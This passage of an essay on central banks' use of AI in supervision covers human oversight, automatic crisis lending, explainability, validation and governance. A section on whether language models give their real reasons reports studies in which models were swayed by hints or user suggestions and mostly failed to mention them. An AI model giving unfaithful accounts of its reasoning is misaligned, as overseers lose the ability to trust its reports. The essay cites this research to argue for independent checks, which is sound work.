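| Crisis, reviewers check | 34.2 | 4.5 | 13% |

Even if the reviewers judge flags as well as before, they have more than two and a half times as many to examine and end up with a much worse list. Their judgment would probably also get worse, since they would have less time for each bank.

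Supervisors also can't find the tenth bank, the one the tool missed in the normal year, by reviewing flags, because it is among the roughly 941 banks without one. If the authority examined 50 of those banks at random, it would have about a 5 percent chance of including the missed bank.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. An authority could reduce over-reliance by having its reviewers work this way, which would take too long for 1,000 banks but is feasible for 58. If it also mixed in some unflagged banks, without telling the reviewers which were which, it could measure whether their judgment added anything, and that would be better evidence of human oversight than a signature.

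### Does the person have time, and does someone have to answer?

In most supervision, there is enough time to check the software's reasoning. An inspection takes weeks, and a dispute about a bank's capital can take months, so a day of checking causes little delay. Supervisors have less time when depositors or lenders are pulling their money out. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides updated in August, estimates that AI agents react to news within seconds and that withdrawals of funding follow within minutes to hours, while the official response takes days to weeks.

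The premise about accountability has a different basis. A supervisor can fine a bank or restrict its payments to shareholders, and the bank is entitled to know who made that decision and why. A parliament can't question or dismiss software. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who remains accountable when AI increasingly shapes the information behind interest-rate decisions. This question concerns the use of AI for advice, the mildest of the four arrangements, so leaving the final decision to a human doesn't fully resolve it.

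A person can be accountable for decisions without approving each one. For example, a governor who signs a rule in advance can answer for what happens each time it applies. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggest that keeping overall accountability is more important than having a person approve every decision.

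But the accountable person needs some real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A tired reviewer who clicks through 58 flags doesn't meet the second condition, even though the reviewer's name is on all of them. A governor who understood the rule before signing it might meet it. I find this premise convincing. It requires a person who can answer for the system, but it doesn't settle how many decisions that person must make.

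### Danielsson's case for automatic responses

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has developed the most serious challenge to the premise about time, mostly with Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. The argument starts with a bank's choice when a shock hits. It can stay, holding its assets or even buying more while they are cheap, or it can run, selling assets and withdrawing its funding from others. The right choice is to stay if the shock passes and to run if it turns into a crisis.

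This is dangerous because each bank's best choice depends on what the others do. If most of them run, prices collapse and the last to leave may go bankrupt. Danielsson illustrates this with Archegos, an investment firm whose failure in 2021 hit several of its banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

Danielsson (2024) analyses how AI affects this choice with a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of decisions that depend on each other. AI can absorb small shocks quickly when the banks' systems all stay. When they run, each has to be first, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours. (Why the systems might all make the same choice is a matter for the discussion of shared providers.)

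A bank's AI will consider the central bank's likely response when deciding whether to run or stay. If help will come only after a committee has met, running is safer, so a slow response makes a crisis more likely as well as harder to contain. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore say that a human-in-the-loop approach to crises won't be sufficient and "may even be counterproductive".

They recommend that authorities get AI engines of their own and connect them to those of the banks, so that supervisors could ask how the banks' systems would react to a shock before it happens. They also propose two kinds of automatic response:

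- A triggered facility would lend to banks without human intervention once market indicators crossed a threshold. The central bank would set the terms in advance, perhaps including the collateral it accepts and the haircut, the discount it applies to the collateral's value.
- A strategic AI facility would watch vulnerabilities build up, simulate possible interventions during stress and carry out the best one, either by itself or with a human on the loop.

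The triggered facility conflicts with Adrian's principle much less than the strategic facility does. A triggered facility doesn't need AI, and people still exercise judgment by setting the threshold and terms before a crisis. The strategic facility would hand a judgment to AI in the middle of a crisis, when Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be least reliable. They don't really resolve this tension. The need for speed is a much stronger reason to decide in advance than to let a model decide during the crisis.

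### Replies and concessions

Cecchetti and colleagues think recalibrating existing tools will probably be enough. They would adjust banks' capital and liquidity requirements to the speed and scale of AI, so banks could survive a faster shock without immediate help. They would also consider wider and more frequent use of circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Adrian is closer to this position, since he expects traditional capital and liquidity buffers to remain central.

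Fair Observer's *The Millisecond Meridian* (2026) goes further and proposes putting friction back into markets to slow them to a speed institutions can handle. Danielsson and Uthemann would answer that competition makes this unrealistic, because a bank that keeps people in the loop loses business to one that doesn't. Authorities can slow some markets with circuit breakers, but these work on exchanges and don't stop a customer from moving a deposit by phone.

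Cecchetti and colleagues accept that central banks' lending facilities may be too slow, and that authorities "may even consider" using AI to manage them at intervals too short for humans. They also agree that supervisors should ideally have their own AI infrastructure, and write that a supervisor with conventional tools will miss emerging risks from advanced AI. But they warn that authorities will probably use very few AI tools and may trust them too much.

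Danielsson and Uthemann admit that AI can't detect the most serious threats to the system and that automatic lending needs safeguards against moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk because help is certain. In the lecture slides, Danielsson adds that authorities using the same models as the banks "inherit the same blind spots". Their agreement with the banks would then look like confirmation when both had made the same mistake. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann also suspect that most authorities will find it close to impossible to fund AI engines of their own, and suggest working with local suppliers instead. Even that looks ambitious for the central banks in the SEACEN Centre survey that have no AI budget.

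The main remaining dispute is how fast the next crisis will be. Danielsson's model shows how AI could speed up a run, but not that it has done so. A central bank doesn't need to settle this before preparing a triggered facility, because the facility would also be useful in a fast crisis unrelated to AI. The case for a strategic AI facility depends much more on Danielsson being right.

### A run while the tool shows low risk

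Suppose a mid-sized bank has a low risk score on a Thursday morning. The supervisor's tool calculates the score from quarterly returns, which classify most of the bank's deposits as stable. That classification could easily be wrong. Another article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) cites the deposit categories used before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 as an example of weak or outdated classification. At ten o'clock a fake video appears of the chief executive admitting that the bank is insolvent. By noon customers have withdrawn 8 percent of deposits, but the score is still low because the quarterly data behind it hasn't been updated.

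None of the four arrangements helps if the score is the only signal and it misses the problem. A manager who approves or monitors the tool's decisions would have none to approve or stop, and autonomous software relying on the score would do nothing. Advice works best, but only if the supervisor has another source of information, such as hourly data from the payment system, and trusts it over a score that has usually been right. The supervisor must also be able to act before the lending committee meets at four.

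A triggered facility could act in time if withdrawals, rather than the score, triggered it. Once withdrawals reached 8 percent, the central bank would automatically lend against collateral the bank had already pledged. If the bank is sound, this is the right response and may well end the run. If the video is fake but the bank is insolvent anyway, the loan would let the quickest customers withdraw all their money, while the losses fell on those who stayed or on the deposit insurer. The haircut would protect only the central bank. Both the withdrawals and the score would look the same whether the bank was sound or insolvent.

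The best compromise is probably to cap the automatic loan at what the bank needs to get through the afternoon. A named official would then have until the evening to decide whether to lend more or close the bank. The official would have to start by ignoring the tool, and would have little time to judge whether the bank is solvent.

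## Explaining and validating the output of an AI tool

An official deciding whether to trust a risk score needs to know what produced it, which is a matter of explainability, and how often such scores have been right, which is a matter of model risk. Adrian uses both terms without defining them.

Regulators have no agreed definition of explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the BIS, lists several, including the US agencies' "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". Unlike the definition given earlier, none of them requires that people be able to check the reasons, which matters because a fluent explanation can be wrong.

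Model risk can come from an error in the model, such as a coding mistake, or from misuse. For example, a model built for small savings banks may work well for them but fail when someone applies it to an investment bank. An explanation can reveal either problem, but finding out how often the model errs requires testing, which risk managers call validation.

### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a supervisor's tool estimates that a bank has a 15 percent chance of getting into serious trouble within a year. People use the word "explanation" for at least four different things the supervisor could say about that estimate.

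| Kind of statement | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | "We use AI to help choose which banks to inspect." | Why the tool picked this bank |
| Readable model | "Our rule gives 15 percent to any bank with low capital and fast deposit growth." | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Explanation computed afterwards | "Low capital added 7 points to the score and fast deposit growth added 6." | Whether this matches how the model works, and whether the score is right |
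| Legal reasons | "Your June return shows capital below the legal minimum, so we are restricting your dividends." | How the supervisor came to look at this bank |

Disclosure is useful, but it doesn't make a model more explainable. Using a readable model helps, because anyone can follow the steps from the bank's figures to the score. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this property "interpretability" and use "explainability" for the reasons behind an output, though they note that the US standards body NIST reverses the two definitions. They also cite research suggesting that people can only understand up to about seven rules, so a decision tree with 500 branches would be hard to follow in practice.

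For opaque models, separate software can compute an explanation after the model has produced its output. One method, LIME, repeatedly makes small changes to a bank's figures, records how the score moves, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for banks with similar figures. A counterfactual explanation finds the smallest change to the figures that would have altered the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect what the model did, and that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is also no accepted standard for judging whether an explanation is correct.

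Legal reasons have a different purpose, which is to show a court, or a bank contesting a decision, that the facts are true and that the law allows the measure. A list of influences on a score doesn't show either. A supervisor could have good legal reasons for restricting a bank that an opaque tool picked out, as long as inspectors established the facts themselves. A model that is easy to understand may still rely on something that the law doesn't let the supervisor act on.

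### A Shapley value worked through

The most common computed explanations use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among the players of a game. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between this bank's score and an ordinary bank's.

Suppose the model gives an ordinary bank a risk of 2 percent. Low capital alone raises this to 6 percent, fast deposit growth alone raises it to 5 percent, and both together raise it to 15 percent. The credit for each input depends on which is added first, so the method averages the credit over both orders.

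| Order | Points for low capital | Points for fast deposit growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 15 − 6 = 9 |
| Deposits first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

The 7 and the 6 add up to 13, the gap between 2 and 15. If the inputs didn't interact, they would add only 4 and 3 points. The other 6 points come from combining the inputs, and the method splits them equally between the two.

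This explains the model's score, but it doesn't explain why the bank is in danger, or even show that it is. The bank's real problem might be bad property loans, which the model has no data on. If the bank were short of cash, it might offer high interest rates and attract a lot of deposits. If the supervisor then made it stop taking new deposits, the score would fall from 15 to 6, but the bank would be no safer. The Shapley values would also still add up if the model had learned from faulty data.

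Two models can give the same bank the same score but different explanations. Suppose another model also gives 2 percent for an ordinary bank and 15 for this one, but gives 10 if only capital is low and 3 if only deposit growth is fast. Its Shapley values are then 10 for low capital and 3 for fast deposit growth, instead of 7 and 6.

Real models have many more inputs. Twenty inputs can come in more than two quintillion orders, so the software estimates the values from a small sample of them. Someone also has to define an "ordinary" bank, since every value is measured against it. A supervisor who compares this bank with other small lenders could get quite different values from one who compares it with the whole banking system.

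### The same test for a language model

A model that summarises examination reports has no set list of inputs, but staff can treat passages as inputs and remove them. Suppose a report contains a worrying passage on loan losses and another on liquidity (the bank's ability to meet demands for cash). Because the model's answers vary, staff run each version of the report 20 times. The summary rates the bank as a high concern in 18 runs with the full report, 8 without the loan-loss passage, 16 without the liquidity passage and 2 without either.

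The same averaging attributes 12 of the 16 additional high ratings to the loan-loss passage and 4 to the liquidity passage. If the model writes that liquidity was the main reason for its rating, that explanation is wrong. But as with the risk score, staff cannot learn anything about the bank itself from the test, since the inspectors who wrote the loan-loss passage may have been mistaken.

Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), in *Supervisory screening with large language models*, ran a similar test on a tool that compares the terms of bank bonds with capital rules and lists possible conflicts. When they rewrote either text so that the two agreed, the model no longer listed the conflict. This is good evidence that the finding came from the wording and not from information about the bank that the model had memorized.

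Removing passages can't show what a summary has left out. To test for omissions, staff could insert a serious finding into old reports and count how often the summaries mention it. Tools that retrieve documents are easier to check. *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (2025) describes one for euro area supervisors that retrieves past findings similar to those of a new inspection, along with the measures that followed. A supervisor can read each past finding and judge whether it is relevant, which is probably more useful than knowing why the model chose it.

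### Do language models give their real reasons?

It would take much less work to ask the model for its reasons, or to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers test how faithful these accounts are by adding a hint to a question, for example that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model mentions the hint.

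Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and found 10,276 such cases. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of them, depending on the model. The average was 69.7 percent with one automated judge and 82.6 percent with another, so the result depends a good deal on the judge. Young thinks more explicit hints partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them in 74.8 percent of cases in this study, compared with 39 percent in an earlier one.

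A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so a supervisor who reads only the finished summary would miss most of them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) counters that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is fair, since leaving something out isn't the same as giving a false reason. The objection is weaker against *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), in which Zhou, Sang and colleagues told models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. They counted a user's suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when given the suggestion, but in no more than one of four attempts without it. Nine of eleven leading models named an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. The results for five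 of the eleven follow.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini looks best in the middle column, but it named the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference, so its statements are nearly useless as explanations.

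Suppose an examiner types "I think liquidity is fine here, but please check" and the model agrees. The examiner can't tell whether the model reached that view independently or just repeated the suggestion. In the experiment, wrong suggestions swayed the leading models fairly rarely, in 0.6 to 5.9 percent of trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 percent of questions about common misconceptions. But when a suggestion did sway a model, the model usually didn't mention it. Special training made a small open model much better at reporting such influence, though about one in six of its statements about it were still wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes work people also rerun the model with each piece of information removed in turn.

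These experiments used quiz and exam questions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested a task closer to supervision. They had four small open models predict the bankruptcy of Polish companies from 20 financial measures. They then asked each model whether each measure raised the predicted risk, lowered it or made no difference, and compared the answers with Shapley values. The answers matched the Shapley values for 15 to 65 percent of the measures, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that the models answered from the names of the measures, treating "profit", for example, as a good sign regardless of how it affected their predictions.

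The models were small and are now old, and the question was about each measure in general rather than a particular company. Still, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) also found frequent mismatches with consumer loans. The paper treats a model's account of itself as a claim to check, which seems right for supervisors too.

### Testing on later periods and past crises

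Someone other than the developers should validate the model, starting with a test on data it hasn't seen. For a risk model, the test data should come from a later period than the training data. Training on returns up to 2019 and testing on returns from 2020 to 2023, for example, imitates how the tool will be used. A random split could put a bank's March return in the training data and its almost identical June return in the test data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The testers also need the figures as they stood at the time, because banks later correct their returns.

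Testing an AI tool on only one later period may not be enough. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, had several GPT models rate how well IMF country reports cover the links between finance and the economy, and used economists' ratings as the benchmark. Accuracy was 71 to 75 percent on reports from 2024 but 44 to 74 percent on those from 2022 and 2023, so an authority that had tested only on the 2024 reports would have overestimated how accurate the models were on other years.

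The next step is to see what the tool would have done before a known crisis. This is awkward with a language model because its training data may include accounts of the crisis. Perez-Cruz and colleagues therefore removed names and dates from the documents when they tested their bond tool on Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank. Both banks had issued Additional Tier 1 bonds, which are meant to absorb losses when a bank gets into trouble.

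Swiss rules required such bonds to take losses before the bank received public support, if not earlier. Credit Suisse's contract added that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, and this condition was disputed after the Swiss supervisor wiped out about CHF 16.5 billion of the bonds in March 2023. Yes Bank's 2013 bond made shareholders bear losses first, a condition the RBI dropped from its rules in 2015. When the RBI restructured the bank in 2020, holders of its 2016 and 2017 bonds lost everything, while the 2013 bond survived. The tool flagged the Credit Suisse clause and the 2013 clause in all five runs, and didn't return the same finding for the two later Yes Bank bonds.

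This is a careful test, but it covers only two banks, which the researchers picked because the clauses were known to have mattered. It can't show how often the tool misses an important clause or flags an unimportant one. The researchers say that before using the tool routinely, authorities would have to measure both error rates on documents that experts have assessed independently.

### Beating a simple benchmark

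A complex tool should also do better than a simple method, such as ranking banks by their capital ratio. Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare the two, because if 10 of 1,000 banks get into trouble, a tool that never flags any bank is right 99 percent of the time.

The bankruptcy study shows how much the choice of measure matters. Only 271 of the 7,027 companies, or 3.9 percent, went bankrupt. A common measure, ROC-AUC, gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen failing company above a surviving one. The four models scored between 0.52 and 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. PR-AUC reflects how many of the flagged companies fail. The models scored between 0.041 and 0.060 on this measure, where guessing would give 0.039, so even the best model's flags would mostly have been false alarms.

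Average error can mislead in the same way, because a forecast can be very accurate for ordinary cases and useless for the few that matter. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (2026), a paper on monitoring housing guarantees, therefore compares forecasting models by both their average error and how many of the rare bad cases they catch.

Ganum and Atashbar also found that the models tended to give higher ratings than the economists did. In a supervisor's tool, ratings that are too high would be more dangerous than ratings that are too low. The models' own confidence was little help in identifying likely errors, since it was only slightly lower on open-ended questions, where they agreed with the economists less often.

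### Watching for drift

Drift is a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change from those reflected in its training data. For example, a model trained when depositors queued at branches to withdraw money may underestimate how fast they can withdraw it by phone. The supervisor can't wait for outcomes to reveal drift, because a one-year forecast takes a year to check. Staff can look for earlier signs by monitoring whether banks' figures still resemble the training data, whether the number of flags jumps, and how often reviewers reject flags.

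A language model from an outside supplier may also give different answers after the supplier updates it. The simplest protection is to keep, say, 50 old reports with agreed answers and run the model on them again after every update. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules on model changes don't make clear what counts as a change when an AI model updates itself as new data come in.

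Staff first have to know how much a tool's answers vary between identical runs. In Ganum and Atashbar's repeated runs, answers were the same for 93 percent of yes-or-no questions and 83 percent of ratings. The bond tool was less stable. Across ten large European banks, it produced 193 distinct findings, of which 45 appeared in all five runs and 56 in only one. A supervisor who ran it once would get a list that depended partly on chance. Ranking findings by how often they recur, as its developers do, is a sensible remedy, but a mistake the tool makes consistently would also rank high.

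### Why good results in calm years prove little

Most countries have had only a few banking crises since they began collecting detailed data. Suppose a tool has been tested on four and caught them all. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a mediocre tool. One that catches only half of all crises would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), and at least three of them 31 percent of the time.

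Data on thousands of banks helps less than it seems to. If 60 banks fail in the same property crash, they fail for much the same reason, so the tester learns about only one crash.

Results from calm years can't show how well a tool will work in a crisis. The tool in the earlier example caught 9 of 10 troubled banks in a normal year but 5 of 10 in a crisis. Suppose a better tool catches 9 of 10 in both. After nine normal years, each tool has caught 81 of 90 troubled banks, and no further testing on those years could tell them apart. Even if the tenth year is a crisis, the weaker tool's ten-year record is 86 out of 100, which still looks respectable.

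Authorities can use data from other countries' crises or simulate crises. Both are worth doing, but foreign banks may differ from domestic ones, and a simulation includes only the risks its designers thought of.

### Explanations or results?

Regulators disagree about whether to insist on explanations or to accept an opaque tool that performs well and test it more rigorously. Only a few have detailed rules on model risk for the firms they oversee (the Reserve Bank of India has drafted some), and those rules already differ. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to treat an outside supplier's model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it, while Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available.

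Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, also writing about regulated firms, lean towards flexibility. They would first ask a firm to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. If the complex model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and it falls only a little short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could accept the shortfall. In return, the firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its output, strengthen human oversight and be ready to switch it off quickly. For calculating capital requirements, they suggest allowing such models only for some exposures, or setting a stricter floor for the results.

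The main argument against banning opaque models is that a ban could stop banks from managing risk better. The Dutch authorities have noted that AI sometimes produces an unintuitive result that turns out to be a better estimate of credit exposure. A reviewer who insists on a plausible explanation would reject that result. Banks might also find a strict rule easy to satisfy on paper, since software can generate an explanation for almost any result.

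Those who insist on explanations reply that nobody can properly challenge an output they don't understand, and that unfair treatment of customers could go unnoticed. Complex models may also improve accuracy less than their supporters assume. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute argued in 2023 that complex models don't always predict better than models that people can interpret.

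How much explanation a central bank's own AI tool needs depends largely on how its output is used. If an opaque model only suggests which banks to visit, its flag works like an anonymous tip, and inspectors need independent evidence for their findings. If the model's score itself leads to a higher capital requirement, the supervised bank needs reasons it can contest, even if the model has performed well in tests.

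Whether a tool needs to be explainable also depends on how quickly the authority learns whether its output was right. Staff can check hundreds of flags a month from software that looks for reporting errors, so it could fairly easily qualify for a waiver on Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' terms. A tool that predicts crises can be checked against events perhaps once a decade, so nobody could show that it was unambiguously better than a simple one. In that case a readable model is safer, even if it does slightly worse in calm years, because experts can at least judge whether its rules would make sense in conditions missing from the data.

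## Internal governance and expertise in a central bank

Someone at the central bank has to decide how much explanation each AI tool needs, check the test results and withdraw a tool that stops working well. Internal governance is the set of roles and rules that settles who does this and what powers they have. Adrian calls for "robust governance" of SupTech but doesn't list its parts. A central bank would need at least seven things:

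- An inventory of all its AI tools, including "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without the IT department's knowledge.
- A ranking of the tools by risk, so that reviewers spend most of their time on the ones that could do the most harm.
- A named owner for each tool, who answers for its results.
- A review by people who didn't build the tool and don't depend on it.
- Rules on which confidential data staff may enter into which tool.
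- A record of incidents, including mistakes that someone caught in time.
- A named person who can switch the tool off without waiting for a committee, and a way to do the work without it.

The inventory has to come first, because a central bank can't rank or review tools it doesn't know about. The power to switch a tool off is the easiest to hold formally without being able to use it. In the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), risk managers from the central banks of seven countries in the Americas warn that accurate and useful tools can quickly become key parts of a central bank's processes. Once the people who used to do the work by hand have moved on, the bank can't switch the tool off without stopping the work.

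### The three lines of defence

Many financial institutions divide risk management among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who use a tool and their managers, who are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk function, a separate department that sets standards and challenges the users' assessment. The third is internal audit, which independently checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. The BIS risk managers want central banks to adapt this model to AI instead of starting from scratch. *AI Projects in Financial Supervisory Authorities*, an IMF working paper (Bains, Conde and colleagues, 2025), also recommends the three lines.

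A tool for reading "fit-and-proper" questionnaires shows how the lines work together. Prospective bank directors fill in these forms so that the supervisor can judge whether they are honest and competent. According to Bains and colleagues, the ECB uses language software to read the forms and flag possible problems. The following example uses an invented tool and invented numbers, but its division of work broadly follows the BIS report.

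The licensing department receives 600 questionnaires a year and spends three hours reading each. It proposes a tool that would cut this to one hour, saving 1,200 hours a year. The head of licensing becomes the owner. Bains and colleagues recommend that the owner state the goal, the expected result and how to measure it. Here, the measure would include correctly identified problems and oversights as well as hours saved.

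In its review, the risk function ranks the tool as high-risk because the forms contain personal information and a mistake could wrongly deny a candidate a job or let a dishonest one through. The function asks for a test on 200 old files, 20 of which have a known problem. The tool finds 17 of the problems but misses three in scanned attachments, which it can't read properly. A committee approves the tool on condition that a case officer reads every attachment.

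Once the tool is in use, the owner's staff track how many forms it flags each month. In the second year the authority redesigns the questionnaire, and the tool begins to skip the section on bankruptcies. A case officer notices this two months later. The owner switches the tool off the same day and records the incident. Staff spend 300 hours rereading the 100 forms processed since the change, and the risk function checks whether the new form has affected any other tool in the inventory.

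Internal auditors check whether the risk function has ever rejected a tool, whether the incident record is complete and whether case officers have met the condition about attachments, but they don't repeat the test. They report to the board that officers skipped the attachments in a third of the files.

After four years, a new electronic form makes most of the tool's work unnecessary. The tool's owner proposes to retire it, the risk function confirms that no other department relies on its output, and the IT department cuts off its access to data. The authority keeps the old records because a rejected candidate may still appeal.

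The incident in this example happened because the people who redesigned the form didn't know that a tool depended on it, not because anyone was careless with the tool itself. The BIS risk managers recommend mapping tools and the people connected with them, which might have prevented the incident.

The three lines can also be weaker than they look. Case officers may check less carefully because they assume the risk function has already checked, and the risk function may approve whatever the data scientists recommend because it doesn't understand the model. Audit usually comes too late to stop a mistake. Three lines are better than one only if each can find something the others missed, which depends mostly on expertise.

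### What the BIS risk managers and the IMF paper recommend

The BIS report covers a central bank's own use of AI in all its functions, including banknote production. The risk managers propose ten actions, starting with setting up an interdisciplinary committee senior enough to get the whole organisation's support. The committee would set principles and a framework for judging projects. The other actions include keeping the inventory, assessing and monitoring risks, reporting incidents and training staff. Altiorem's summary of the report, *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, also mentions retiring tools when appropriate.

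The most concrete part is a table of controls for generative AI, which includes four examples of practices to prohibit:

- publishing AI-generated documents without proper review because they are urgent;
- using generative AI in critical processes before it is well calibrated;
- training generative models on sensitive information;
- letting generative tools modify their own algorithms.

A central bank could put these four rules into a staff policy almost unchanged. The ban on skipping review is the best of them, because a crisis will give people an excuse to skip it. Other suggestions in the table are to check network traffic for shadow AI (tools used without approval) and to treat all model output as a draft for an expert to review.

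Another control is to use only "explicable" AI outcomes. If this means staff must know the model's real reasons, it would rule out most uses of language models, because the explanations these models generate often omit what influenced their output. The control makes more sense if it requires staff to be able to justify the result from the documents.

Bains and colleagues write for supervisors and focus on how to run a project. They recommend starting with modest projects, and the BIS risk managers similarly consider it safer to begin with non-critical internal processes. The IMF paper also explains why AI projects fit poorly with public budgets, which suit projects with a known delivery date and a fixed result. An AI team often has to redo earlier work when the data turn out to be poor, so a supervisor that has promised its finance department a finished tool by December may feel pressure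 to launch one that failed its tests.

For deciding whether to start at all, Bains and colleagues borrow a checklist called D.A.T.A. from research on big data projects, as many as 85 percent of which fail according to a study they cite. It has four yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the organisation have access to data that is valuable and rare?
2. Can employees use the data to create solutions?
3. Can the organisation's technology provide the solution?
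4. Does the solution comply with laws and ethics?

Each yes to the checklist's four questions earns a point. Four points mean that success is likely, three that the project needs critical adjustments, and two that success is unlikely. A project with no points should stop immediately. The checklist is quick to use, but a public authority should not add up the answers, because a project that fails only the legal question scores three, the same as one that only needs a faster computer. A supervisor should treat legality as a condition for going ahead and score only the other three questions.

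The two documents cover most of the seven elements, though with different emphases.

| Element | BIS risk managers | Bains and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | List all AI tools and look for shadow AI | Catalogue the data and record each model's life cycle |
| Ranking by risk | Sort projects by the sensitivity of their data | Match governance to a tool's complexity and impact |
| Owner | Separate the roles of owner, developer, user and validator | Leave low-impact tools to a business owner; consider a board committee for high-impact ones |
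| Independent review | Second and third lines | Second and third lines; auditors who understand complex models well enough to challenge them |
| Confidential data | Decide by classification what may go into AI models | Mask data or remove identifying details |
| Incidents | Report anomalies and incidents | Prepare to detect, respond to and recover from security breaches |
| Stopping a tool | Let people override its decisions | Have an exit plan for outside suppliers |

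Ranking AI tools by their impact on decisions can give the opposite result to ranking them by the sensitivity of their data. Software that picks banks for inspection using only their published accounts has a large impact on decisions but handles no sensitive data. A grammar checker that reads the confidential minutes of an interest-rate meeting has little impact on decisions, but a leak could move markets. A central bank should probably rank each tool both ways and apply the stricter of the two results.

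Adrian's post has none of this detail, although the working paper came from his own department nine months earlier. A blog post has to be short, and the paper is officially research in progress that doesn't necessarily represent the IMF's views. Still, a governor who read only the post would know that governance was important but not what to ask staff for. Adrian's warning about over-reliance in a crisis is a useful addition to both documents. A committee could act on it by asking each tool's owner what staff would do if the tool was wrong during a bank run.

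### How many central banks have rules

The most detailed figures come from the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum of central bank statisticians and economists based at the BIS. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) report on its first survey devoted to the subject in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*. Sixty jurisdictions answered the survey between September and November 2024. The committee has 110 members, according to the BIS's *2025 Annual Report of the Irving Fisher Committee on Central Bank Statistics* (2026), which means many did not take part. Europe accounted for 48 percent of the answers and Africa for 6 percent.

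Thirty percent of the central banks had an internal policy on using AI, and another 5 percent had a published one. A further 33 percent were drafting a policy, and 32 percent had none. Since 88 percent were already using generative AI, at least 53 percent must have been using it without a finished AI policy.

Three quarters of the central banks still restricted the use of AI tools, for example by blocking certain websites or allowing confidential information only on separate systems, often without internet access. This is a sensible first step, but blocking websites doesn't teach staff how to check a summary from a tool they are allowed to use. Strict blocking may also encourage people to use their own phones, where the central bank can't see what they are doing.

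The 5 percent with a public AI policy amounts to about three central banks, so outsiders can seldom compare a central bank's rules for itself with its rules for the banks it supervises. Publishing the policy without security details would have few drawbacks and would let other central banks copy it.

Individual business areas had developed 68 percent of the AI projects, and only 39 percent of the central banks had a central structure for governing AI. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in letting departments build their own tools, because departments work quickly and know what they need. However, nobody may be supervising the risks across the organisation. For example, two departments could buy the same tool, and one could find a fault a year before the other does.

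Central banks in emerging markets had fewer rules on AI than those in advanced economies. About half had no guidelines, and many of these didn't intend to write any, while most in advanced economies had at least begun. Only 28 percent of emerging-market banks had a function that coordinated AI across the bank, compared with 52 percent in advanced economies. Yet a larger share of emerging-market banks expected to spend at least 5 percent of their budget on AI within three years, so many seem likely to have AI tools before they have a function to coordinate them.

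The Irving Fisher Committee's next report on the subject was Cova's *AI readiness in central banks*, published on 28 October 2026. On the same day, the Polish business magazine CEO Magazyn Polska reported in *Banki centralne stawiają na AI. Cyberbezpieczeństwo przed polityką pieniężną* (2026) the BIS's finding that central banks expect AI to have the largest impact in cyber security and a much smaller one in monetary policy. These expectations have changed little since the 2024 survey, in which central banks also had high hopes for AI in cyber security and more modest ones for their core policy work.

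However, AI has become a higher priority. Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning* reports that 50 percent of 44 central banks call it a key goal of their strategic plans in 2026, up from 30.8 percent in 2025. Governance may have improved too, because the central banks that were drafting an AI policy in late 2024 have had two years to finish. If all of them did, 68 percent of the 2024 respondents would now have a policy, and the rest would still have to start one.

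### Too few people to check the work

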